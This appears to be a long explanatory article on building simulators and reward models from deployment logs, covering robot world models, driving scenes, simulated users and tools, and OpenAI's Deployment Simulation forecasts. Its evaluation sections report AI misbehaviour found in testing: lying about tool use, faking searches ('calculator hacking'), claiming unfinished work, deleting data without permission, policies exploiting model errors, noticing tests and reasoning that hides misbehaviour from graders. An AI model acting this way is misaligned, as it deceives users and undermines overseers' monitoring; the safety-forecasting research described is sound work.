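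One response is to record a range of plausible values instead of a single best fit. *D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026) describes a robot system that does this by varying one parameter at a time while holding the others at their current estimates. Wen and Wang note that these ranges can mislead when parameters depend on each other. For example, if the system holds the mass at 1 kg and tolerates a 5% error in the force, friction appears to lie between 0.19 and 0.21, even though 0.4 fits just as well with a lighter box. The system also accepts a new parameter value only if replaying the latest stretch of motion does not noticeably increase any measured error, but simulators A and B would both pass that check on a slow push.

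A better response is to collect a record that can distinguish between the candidates. *BioAgent-World* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) keeps several models that fit the observations, runs the same task in each and checks where the results differ. It then selects the real measurement that should most reduce the risk of a wrong decision for the resources it takes. If A and B are equally likely, a guess about whether the box will fall has a 50% chance of being wrong. Another slow push would leave that risk unchanged, but weighing the box would remove nearly all of it.

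Zhang and colleagues used their system to simulate laboratory work such as opening tubes and moving liquids. Policies trained only on its simulated data succeeded 87% to 92% as often as policies trained on the same amount of real data. This result covers the whole system, so it does not show how much the choice of measurements contributed.

### Learned dynamics models

Unlike parameter fitting, a learned dynamics model can correct for something the equations leave out, such as a loose object rolling around inside the box, if the effect appears in the records. The model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and training minimises the squared error of these predictions on recorded steps.

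Small errors can grow over a long simulated run. *SkyJEPA* (2026), on the control of small drones, explains the mechanism. During training, the model's input is always a real recorded state. In a simulated run, each prediction becomes the input for the next one, so the model soon works from states that are slightly off the true path. If every prediction adds an error of 1 mm and the system multiplies existing errors by *L* at each step, then

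```
error after k steps = 1 mm × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))
```

With *L* = 0.9, as for a ball settling in a bowl, the error after 50 steps is about 1 cm. With *L* = 1 it is 5 cm, and with *L* = 1.1, as for a pole balanced on its end, it is 1.2 metres. Real errors are less regular, but Lambert and Pister (2022) likewise found in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* that the system's own dynamics affected the size and shape of the error more than anything else they studied. Tasks with a lot of contact are especially hard, because a tiny shift can determine whether a gripper touches an object. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), several remedies help but none eliminates the problem.

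Training a policy in the model makes this problem worse, because the policy moves towards actions with high predicted rewards, and some of the highest predictions are mistakes. If the records contain only slow pushes, the model may wrongly predict that a hard shove leaves the box exactly on target. Training then favours the shove, and no simulated run corrects the error. The same selection effect makes Q-learning overrate unrecorded actions, but here the error is in the predicted motion.

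*MOPO* (2020) introduced a widely used safeguard, which subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain:

```
penalised reward = predicted reward − λ · u(s, a)
```

Here *u* estimates the model's error for action *a* in state *s*, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.9 for the shove with an uncertainty of 0.5, and 0.7 for a slow push with an uncertainty of 0.1. With λ = 1, the shove scores 0.4 and the slow push scores 0.6, so training favors the slow push. With λ = 0.25, the scores are 0.775 and 0.675, so training favors the shove.

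*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) compared values of λ in an experiment with a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Policies trained with λ at 0.5 or less earned high rewards in the learned model by exploiting its errors. At 2.0 or more they became too cautious, and 1.0 gave a good balance. These values depend on the scale of the rewards, so λ would need to be tuned again for another robot.

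MOPO also comes with a guarantee:

```
true score of the learned policy ≥ highest value, over all policies π, of
                                   [ true score of π − 2λ · ε_u(π) ]
```

where ε_u(π) is the model error that policy π would incur according to *u*. Take λ = 1 and two possible policies. One scores 80 with an error of 5, and the other scores 95 with an error of 20. Their values in the brackets are 70 and 55, so the learned policy should score at least 70. The better policy adds nothing to the guarantee because it passes through situations the model predicts badly.

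The guarantee holds only if *u* is at least as large as the model's true error, and records cannot confirm that for actions nobody has tried. In practice, engineers estimate *u* from several trained networks. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO's estimate as the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts. This estimate also penalises outcomes that are random but well recorded, such as the roll of a die. Disagreement between the networks is a better sign of missing data, since it should shrink as records accumulate.

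*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that such penalties were good at detecting wrong predictions but worse at detecting distance from the records. The two differ because a model sometimes predicts well in unfamiliar situations. The penalties therefore give the policy more freedom to depart from the data than conservative Q-learning, which lowers the scores of unfamiliar actions even if their effects are easy to predict.

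### BREMEN

BREMEN (Behavior-Regularized Model-Ensemble), the few-deployment method of Matsushima and colleagues described in the first section, is an early alternative to an uncertainty penalty. It relies on improving a copy of the deployed policy in small steps. BREMEN trains the copy by imitation on the latest batch of records only, but trains its dynamics models on all the records so far. At each step of a simulated rollout, it picks one of these models at random, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit the errors of any one model.

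The other methods tested often made no progress when limited to the same 5 to 10 deployments. Matsushima and colleagues also tested how well their method learned from a single fixed dataset. The table gives average scores on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy that collected the dataset scored about 4,100.

| Method | 1,000,000 steps | 100,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
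| Imitating the old policy | 4,281 | 4,266 | 4,230 |
| BRAC (no dynamics model) | 7,192 | 2,505 | −597 |
| ME-TRPO (several models, no copying) | 1,804 | 2 | −73 |
| BREMEN | 8,055 | 6,095 | 5,823 |

ME-TRPO also uses several models and small updates, so its poor results suggest that starting from a copy of the old policy matters a lot. BREMEN's advantage over BRAC was largest on small datasets, which is useful when each deployment produces little data.

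BREMEN's gains varied across tests. On a four-legged robot with 50,000 steps, it scored 1,347 and plain imitation scored 1,270, a difference well within the variation between runs. In all the tests, a standard physics simulator stood in for the real world. When BREMEN learns from scratch, its first deployed policy moves at random, which few companies would allow on a real machine. A company would more likely start from a policy that already works, as in the fixed-dataset test.

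### Building new driving scenes from recordings

Records can also supply new situations for a policy to practise in. *SimScale* (Tian, Li et al., 2025) built a driving simulator from about 100,000 recorded scenarios in nuPlan, a public collection of human driving. Human drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. DAgger fills this gap by asking an expert what to do after the learner's mistakes, while *SimScale* uses a program in place of the expert.

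The system first rebuilds each recorded street in 3D, so it can render camera images from positions the car never occupied. It then moves the car off its recorded path, by up to 2 metres sideways and 20 metres along the road, while the other vehicles react. From the new position, one version of the program finds a human trajectory that leads back towards the recorded drive. Another uses a rule-based planner with exact information about the surrounding traffic. Together they produced 384,000 simulated scenes, which the team mixed with the real recordings to train three types of driving policy.

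Adding the simulated scenes to the training data raised the driving score by up to 2.9 points on 12,146 held-out real scenarios. The score combines measures such as progress and comfort, with heavy penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The gain was up to 8.6 points on a harder benchmark, which includes 4,164 synthetic scenes made with the same 3D technique as the training data. Some of that larger gain could come from having trained on similar images. The gain on real recordings is better evidence, although it does not show how the policies would perform on an actual road.

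Tian and colleagues also found that performance kept improving as they added simulated scenes, even with no new recordings. A company could therefore get more from the records it already has. But the scenes vary ordinary drives in ways the designers chose, and a deployed policy may fail in situations those variations don't cover.

### Matching a trial or practising a failure

Two robot systems published in September 2026 start from the deployed policy's trials but use different tests to decide whether a simulation is good enough. SimEX edits the simulator until it reproduces what happened in a trial. F4R rebuilds the scene of a failure in simulation and keeps the reconstruction only if the policy also does badly there.

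*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write robot control programs from a shared toolbox of functions. The toolbox first improves through practice in simulation. The robot then makes five real attempts at each task, over about ten minutes in total. After each attempt, the system replays the program in the simulator, and a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs code) compares the two recordings. If the simulator does not reproduce the behaviour behind the result, the agent edits the simulator and replays the program again. The agent also proposes four repairs to the toolbox, tests them in the corrected simulator and chooses what to try next on the robot.

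SimEX succeeded in 26 of 30 real trials of moving plates, folding a towel and scanning barcodes, while the best alternative succeeded in 3. It is less clear how much of this came from correcting the simulator, because no test removed that correction alone. In barcode tests where a second simulator stood in for reality, SimEX succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 58% for a version that repaired the toolbox directly from each recording. But that version also left out the agent's explicit hypotheses and the comparison of several repairs. Removing only the hypotheses lowered success to 72%, and allowing only one repair lowered it to 78%.

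*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to identify the earliest cause of a failed attempt. It then rebuilds the scene in a simulator and runs the original policy there. It keeps the scene if the policy succeeds in at most 70% of runs, and otherwise repeats the diagnosis and reconstruction. After three rejections, it stops trying to reproduce the specific failure and varies the whole task broadly.

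F4R creates variations of each scene it keeps by changing the conditions linked to the failure, such as the position of a cup. It adapts earlier successful rollouts to these variations and trains the policy on the adapted rollouts and the original real data. It then trains the policy further in the same scenes with reinforcement learning. The table shows real-world results on four tasks under conditions taken from deployment failures.

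| Training | Successes in 80 trials |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 21 |
| One hour of new human demonstrations of the failed cases | 57 |
| Simulated training with broad variation | 62 |
| F4R | 72 |

The comparison with broad variation is the most informative because both methods used the same policy design, real data and amount of simulated practice. The difference of ten successes is a little over two standard errors, so concentrating on failures probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

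The two acceptance rules suit different purposes. SimEX uses the simulator to predict which repair will work on the robot, so the simulator has to respond as the real world would, at least in the respects that decided the trial. F4R uses the simulator for practice, and a policy learns little from scenes it already handles well. It also learns little by trial and error from scenes that are too hard. Under the failure conditions, reinforcement learning without the adapted demonstrations raised success only from 26% to 33%, while the demonstrations alone raised it to 84%.

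SimEX risks fitting a single trial for the wrong reason. If a box slides too far, the agent can reduce the simulated friction or increase the speed at which the robot releases the box, and either change may reproduce the trial. If the agent chooses the wrong change, a bad repair can look good in simulation. The same agent edits the simulator, judges by eye whether it matches the trial, and proposes the repairs, so one mistaken idea can affect all three steps. The next real attempt may reveal the mistake, but five attempts cover few conditions.

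F4R's rule favours simulated scenes that are difficult for the policy, even if the real scenes are not. If a policy succeeds in 80% of real attempts under some condition, F4R will reject an accurate copy of the scene, which also shows about 80% success, but accept an inaccurate copy that shows 20%. Yu and colleagues report these same real and simulated success rates for a policy that hung a cup on a rack. Across 24 policies, simulated and real success rates were clearly correlated (*r* = 0.76), but two policies for stacking bowls ranked in the opposite order in simulation. One succeeded in 50% of real trials and 78% of simulated ones, while the other succeeded in 80% of real trials and 51% of simulated ones.

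F4R also gives every accepted failure equal weight, so training emphasizes a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts as much as one that occurs once in ten. Keeping the original real data in training limits the harm to performance under normal conditions. Without that data, success under those conditions fell from 94% to 85%.

A more reliable rule would compare the policy's success rate in the rebuilt scene with its rate over repeated real attempts under the same conditions. This would keep accurate scenes in which the policy fails only occasionally and reject scenes that are hard only because the simulator is wrong. Twenty real attempts would distinguish a success rate of 20% from one of 80%, but not 70% from 80%.

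## Simulating users and tools from logged conversations

A support agent works with customers and software rather than physical objects, so its developers have no equations to correct. They can simulate the customers and software from logged conversations. Suppose the customer in the failed printer conversation from earlier answered the old agent's question about the blinking lights with "the orange one" before getting the bad driver advice.

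*Replaying* keeps this conversation up to "the orange one", deletes the old agent's next reply and lets the new agent write its own. A *user simulator* is a model that writes the customer's messages after that. A *tool simulator* is a model that produces plausible results in place of software the agent calls, such as a warranty database.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
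| Replaying | How the new agent replies in situations the old agent reached | What the customer would do next, or situations only the new agent would reach |
| User simulator | How mistakes and misunderstandings build up over several messages | How real customers would react, except where the model resembles them |
| Tool simulator | Which actions the agent would attempt, without risk to live systems | Whether those actions would really have worked |

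Replaying is the most faithful of these methods because everything the new agent reads comes from a real conversation. But the old agent wrote part of that conversation, so a new agent that would never have asked about the lights still has to continue from the customer's answer.

### How Deployment Simulation works

In June 2026 OpenAI published a forecasting method based on replaying, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

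1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in a setup that resembles the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for a grader, a language model that labels the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
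5. After release, the same grader labels the new model's real replies, and the team compares the two rates.

The team studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were kinds of deception or evasion, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

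The conversations came only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The data also excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, traffic from other companies' software and from OpenAI's coding product Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore describe only part of OpenAI's traffic, and a company whose riskiest conversations involve attachments would learn little about them this way.

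Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It classified nearly all examples from conventional tests as tests, often because of cues such as exam-style questions.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual safety test consists of difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this test with Deployment Simulation in cases where the real rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

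The sample is small, and three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. None of the models had failed those prompts, so the test predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, Deployment Simulation scores 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts score 16 of 27.

A forecast that nothing will change is a harder baseline to beat. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation came closer than this baseline to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. A statistical test found no evidence that it was better overall (*p* = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

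The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. The "no change" forecast is the rate for GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. *Calculator hacking* means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though the model had done a search. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Excluding calculator hacking and fabricated facts would have given Deployment Simulation the better average score, but a developer deciding whether to release a model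 cannot know in advance which forecasts to exclude.

The team froze these forecasts in April 2026, after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the outcomes. An earlier set, registered before the release, did not beat "no change" either. The team made its forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. This is useful for ranking common problems, but less useful for a release decision if an occasional forecast is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

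The audit for new misbehaviour had one success, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before release, although the team established this only afterwards. The audit will probably miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 1 million simulated ones.

The grader also uses the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this newer model's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did, so the same grader could miss more deception.

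### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation does not reproduce the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release. This gives three rates for each behaviour:

- *F*, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replying to GPT-5.2's conversations
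- *S*, from GPT-5.4 replying to its own conversations in the simulator
- *R*, the real rate

```
F / R  =  (F / S)  ×  (S / R)
total     shift in     environment
error     conversations mismatch
```

*F* and *S* use the same model and simulator, so they differ only in the conversations. *S* and *R* use the same model and the same kind of conversations, so they differ mainly in the environment. The errors from these two differences can offset each other. For example, if the shift in conversations doubles a forecast and the environment mismatch halves it, the forecast is correct by chance.

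The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect simulator, no error would have exceeded a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight (21 ÷ 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected. Calculator hacking also requires the model to use a browser, so even a small difference in how the simulator handled tools could have changed its rate a lot.

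The shift in conversations was probably modest because the data came from successive versions of the same product, only weeks or months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that the shift may be larger if a new model has quite new abilities. Rates also varied from week to week while the same model was deployed, often by more than they changed between models. This suggests that it is better to replay the most recent conversations, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of the variation.

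Running both the old and the new model in the same simulator can reduce the effect of its flaws, provided it distorts both models' behaviour equally. If it reproduces only one in ten cases of a behaviour for each model, both rates are far too low but their ratio is right. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes its forecasts this way, predicting, for example, about 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

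Replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations gave estimates that were off by a median factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had made before GPT-5.5's release, because it had since changed the simulator too much. Checkable forecasts are a main attraction of the method, so a developer should keep a working copy of the old simulator until it has checked its forecasts.

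### Forecasting from public conversations

Outside researchers, who cannot replay OpenAI's private logs, can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat is also a source of training data for reward models. Its users agreed to release their chats in exchange for free access between April 2023 and May 2024. The conversations were two to three years old when Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether they could still predict the behaviour of new models.

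In one test, each model wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, and the rates of misbehaviour were compared with those in real use. In Williams and colleagues' version, which covered GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

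Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors in six categories linked to *agentic* use, in which a model carries out tasks with tools instead of only answering. These include lying about tools, promising to work in the background and calculator hacking. Raw errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This figure includes two more models than the 2.44 average and, unlike that average, does not adjust the rates for very small counts, so the two are not on the same scale.

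The weakness is unsurprising, because two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and few resembled a long task with tools. WildChat did reveal calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. An old public dataset can therefore show that a model has such a fault, but is a poor guide to how often the fault will occur.

Outside researchers usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

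### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result can depend on files or websites that have since changed. Recreating their earlier state exactly is often impossible. Giving an untested model access to the live systems is dangerous because the model could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model produce the tool results. They tested it on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had done with GPT-5.4, replaying the last part of each with GPT-5.5. The tool simulator had four aids:

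- the original run, so that it could give the same answer to the same request
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool requests and results
- read-only access to network services

A judge model then compared the real run with the simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid the team tested helped on its own. The original run is useful partly because it preserves failures such as a lost connection, and models often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. The original run helps less when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one.

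OpenAI has since used tool simulation before releasing newer models. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated runs of GPT-5.6 Sol passed as real 42% of the time, and those of GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. The simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its employees used the model.

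To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the gap between Astra's rate and the original traffic's may reflect Astra's own tendencies. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model showed such awareness. This supports the comparison between the models, but Astra may behave differently when its reasoning does not mention a possible test.

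Real records help even when simulating simple tools. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares two ways to simulate 14 tools from the workplace app Lark, using 50 real interactions, half of them failures. Simulators built only from the documentation returned generic error messages. Those built from observations of the tools' behavior reproduced the specific error codes and formats, and scored roughly three times as high on two measures of text overlap with the real responses. Testing a support agent only on generic errors might never reveal how it handles the specific codes its warranty database returns.

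Training can tolerate some simulator mistakes that would spoil a prediction. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool. Whether the simulated forecast for Seattle is correct matters less than whether the agent learns to choose the right tool, enter the right city and date, and use the result consistently. The paper cites earlier work in which agents trained with a small model simulating web search did about as well as agents trained with real search, and agents trained with a larger simulator did even better. This is evidence that training with simulated tools can improve a policy, at least for search.

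*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea more widely, using two methods. One expands a small set of example tasks into many varied rollouts for agents to imitate. The other trains agents by reinforcement learning, with a language model providing feedback in place of a working environment.

### Training a model to play the user

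The easiest way to simulate a customer is to tell an ordinary assistant model to act like one, as Tablan and colleagues did in their banking tests. But developers train assistants to be clear, complete and cooperative, and real customers are often none of these.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained a model on the user's side of real conversations. They started with 384,336 WildChat conversations after removing near-duplicates, and used about 344,000 for training. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted, without the details. A conversation with three user messages then gave four training examples:

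1. Given the summary, predict the first message.
2. Given the summary and the conversation so far, predict the second message.
3. Do the same for the third message.
4. After the assistant's last reply, predict that the user leaves.

Developers set the topic through the summary, and the simulator generates the wording. If the summary included every detail, the simulator would mostly repeat it. Starting from a model with no assistant training also worked better than starting from a fully trained assistant.

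The table compares the resulting model, UserLM-8b, with GPT-4o prompted to play a user. The last column gives figures for real users where available.

| Measure | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Word overlap with the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy in ending the conversation (F1, out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
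| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Stays in the role of user | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeps to its original goal | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

GPT-4o did especially badly at staying in role. In the test for this, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o usually went back to acting as an assistant and answered its own question.

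The assistant's score also depended on which model simulated the user. GPT-4o scored 74.6% as the assistant on maths and coding tasks when it also simulated the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, which is plausible, but no real people did these tasks for comparison. UserLM-8b also added requirements to the tasks, such as a particular function name, and some of the drop could come from requirements that real users would not add.

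Newer assistants still simulate users unconvincingly by some measures. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) scores how far simulated users' behaviour in coding conversations is from that of real users. Real users scored 0.32, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.68. In *PRISM-X* (2026), simulated users averaged 3.41 out of 10 for flattery and agreement, compared with 1.18 for real users talking to the same models. The simulated users also preferred general policy topics such as remote work, while real people raised abortion, immigration and recent news.

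*SWE-Together* (2026) reports a more favorable result. Four people compared real and simulated users in coding sessions and picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. This can be true alongside the negative findings, because each simulated conversation may look natural while the whole set is too uniform. A company testing a support agent needs conversations that are both natural and varied, since rare kinds of customers cause many of the failures.

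*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) finds that models with at most a billion parameters can imitate customers well when trained on real customers' messages. Conversations from GPT-4o-mini, a larger model given only instructions, scored very low for realism. However, not all the human judges were experts in technical support, so they could have missed technical errors, such as an impossible printer fault, in messages that sounded natural.

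### Does training with simulated users help real ones?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training with simulated users improves a policy. Deployment Simulation forecasts a model's behaviour, and Naous and colleagues used their simulator to test an assistant, so neither result shows that such training helps.

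They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. Each conversation had up to five user messages, and two language models scored the result. Some simulators were an ordinary model told to act as a user, with or without extra help. Another was the same model trained on real users' messages from WildChat. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original one, where 50% means no improvement. WildBench is a set of difficult real requests, graded by other language models.

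| Simulated user during training | WildBench | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Told to act as a user | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Given a real opening message | 59.9% | – |
| Given a personality | 61.3% | – |
| Trained on real users' messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The last column comes from 283 people who did writing tasks with two assistants side by side. Training the assistant with the ordinary role-playing model gave them no detectable benefit, while training it with the more realistic simulator gave a clear but moderate one. The assistant trained with the realistic simulator beat the one trained with the role-playing model in 57.3% of comparisons.

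The score of the assistant trained with the role-playing model rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it was tested with that same simulated user. With the realistic user, it scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the assistant trained with that user. A developer who tests an agent only with the simulator it was trained with can therefore mistake adaptation to that simulator for general improvement. Testing with a different simulator can catch this with little extra work.

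Making the trained simulator larger significantly improved the assistant, whose win rate on WildBench rose to 75.0% with a 32-billion-parameter simulator. Making the role-playing model larger brought no significant improvement. A larger model learns to imitate real users more closely when it trains on their messages, whereas a more capable role-playing model may only write more fluently.

The gains were largest in creative writing and not significant in maths and coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. A support agent has to do both, so training with realistic customers might teach it to ask better questions about the printer, but probably not to diagnose a fault it knows nothing about.

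There is less direct evidence on support tasks. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained a retail-service agent with either a smaller or a larger model playing the customer. Halfway through training, each agent did better with the customer it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points, but this advantage had disappeared by the end. Each agent was trained only once and tested on 34 tasks, so the experiment does not show which simulator is better, and it involved no real customers.

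Suh and colleagues add that a simulator must stay realistic as the assistant changes. Their simulator was trained on people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which don't show how people would react to an assistant that behaves very differently. This is a form of poor coverage, and it is one reason Cursor gives for training on real users instead.

Suh and colleagues suggest starting short simulated conversations from points in real ones, so that errors have less time to build up. They also suggest retraining the simulator as new conversations arrive. For the printer agent, that would mean updating the simulated customer after each round, using customers' replies to both the latest agent and earlier ones.

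## Training reward models on users' reactions

A simulated customer can keep a conversation going, but training a support agent also requires a score for each of its replies. Reward models provide these scores, and companies usually train them on comparisons made by paid annotators. Deployment records contain users' reactions to the agent, which are cheaper but noisier than annotators' comparisons.

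### Learning from pairs of replies

In the usual method, an annotator reads a request and two replies to it, then picks the better reply. The reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number, scores both. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical model from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

```
P(reply 1 preferred to reply 0) = σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀) )
σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
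```

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y*₁ and *y*₀ are the replies and *R* is the score. If a reply asking about the printer's lights scores 2.0 and one telling the customer to reinstall the driver scores 0.5, the model predicts that annotators will prefer the question 82% of the time. Training minimises −log σ(*R*(chosen) − *R*(rejected)), which is 0.20 if the annotator picked the question and 1.70 if they picked the driver advice.

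Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A 2.0 for a printer reply and a 2.0 for a refund reply therefore need not mean the same quality. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. It reports that score differences between prompts often reflected style or conversation length, so a low score did not reliably show that a prompt was hard.

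Deployment seldom yields pairs of responses to compare, because a customer normally sees only one reply. In *LLM-Auction*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with chatbot advertising, where logs show clicks only for the response the user received. Airbnb collected pairs by showing support staff two suggestions, but customers who need help have little patience for comparing drafts.

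### What the records contain instead

| Signal | Likely meaning | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A rating, such as a thumbs-up or a heart | The user liked the reply | The user is friendly, or is ending the chat |
| An edit that a staff member keeps | The edited reply is better than the draft | The editor has a different style, or knew something the agent could not |
| A complaint | The reply was wrong or unhelpful | The reply was right but unwelcome |
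| A follow-up question | The user is interested | The reply was unclear |
| Leaving | The problem is solved | The user gave up |

Of these signals, only an edit produces a pair of replies to the same request, the draft and the edited version. The other signals each concern a single reply.

Ratings are the easiest reactions to interpret, but they are rare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's AI assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. They trained a model to predict hearts, using a million examples in which they had raised the share with hearts to 10%. They then used the model to score ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests, which makes the model a useful check before release. But none of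 the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the result does not show that the scores stay accurate once a policy is trained on them.

A signal's meaning also depends on the product. Nie and colleagues treat a user writing again within ten minutes as a good sign. That makes sense for a character people chat with for fun, but a customer getting help with a printer who writes again that soon may be reporting that the fix failed. Even for its own product, Meta's team found that user signals were still noisy after extensive filtering. The team kept annotators' comparisons as its main source of reward and used predictions of thumbs-ups and continued chats only to help select training examples.

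### How WildReward labels follow-up messages

In February 2026, Peng, Qi and colleagues tried to do without any annotators' comparisons in *WILDREWARD*. They took conversations from a larger release of WildChat and used each user's next message to infer how good the previous reply was.

1. They kept English and Chinese conversations and removed those that needed images, tools or outside documents.
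2. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, classify a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages. It found 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In a check by hand, 86% of the neutral messages were unrelated new requests and the rest were follow-up questions on the same topic.
3. For the full dataset, the model chose among five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. It had to choose neutral unless it saw strong evidence for something else.
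4. The team relabelled a neutral message as positive if it was close in meaning to a positive one within two turns of the same conversation. This added about 12,310 positive examples.
5. They corrected about 572 labels where a user had complained about a justified refusal.
6. They dropped the remaining neutral cases, which left about 186,000 examples.

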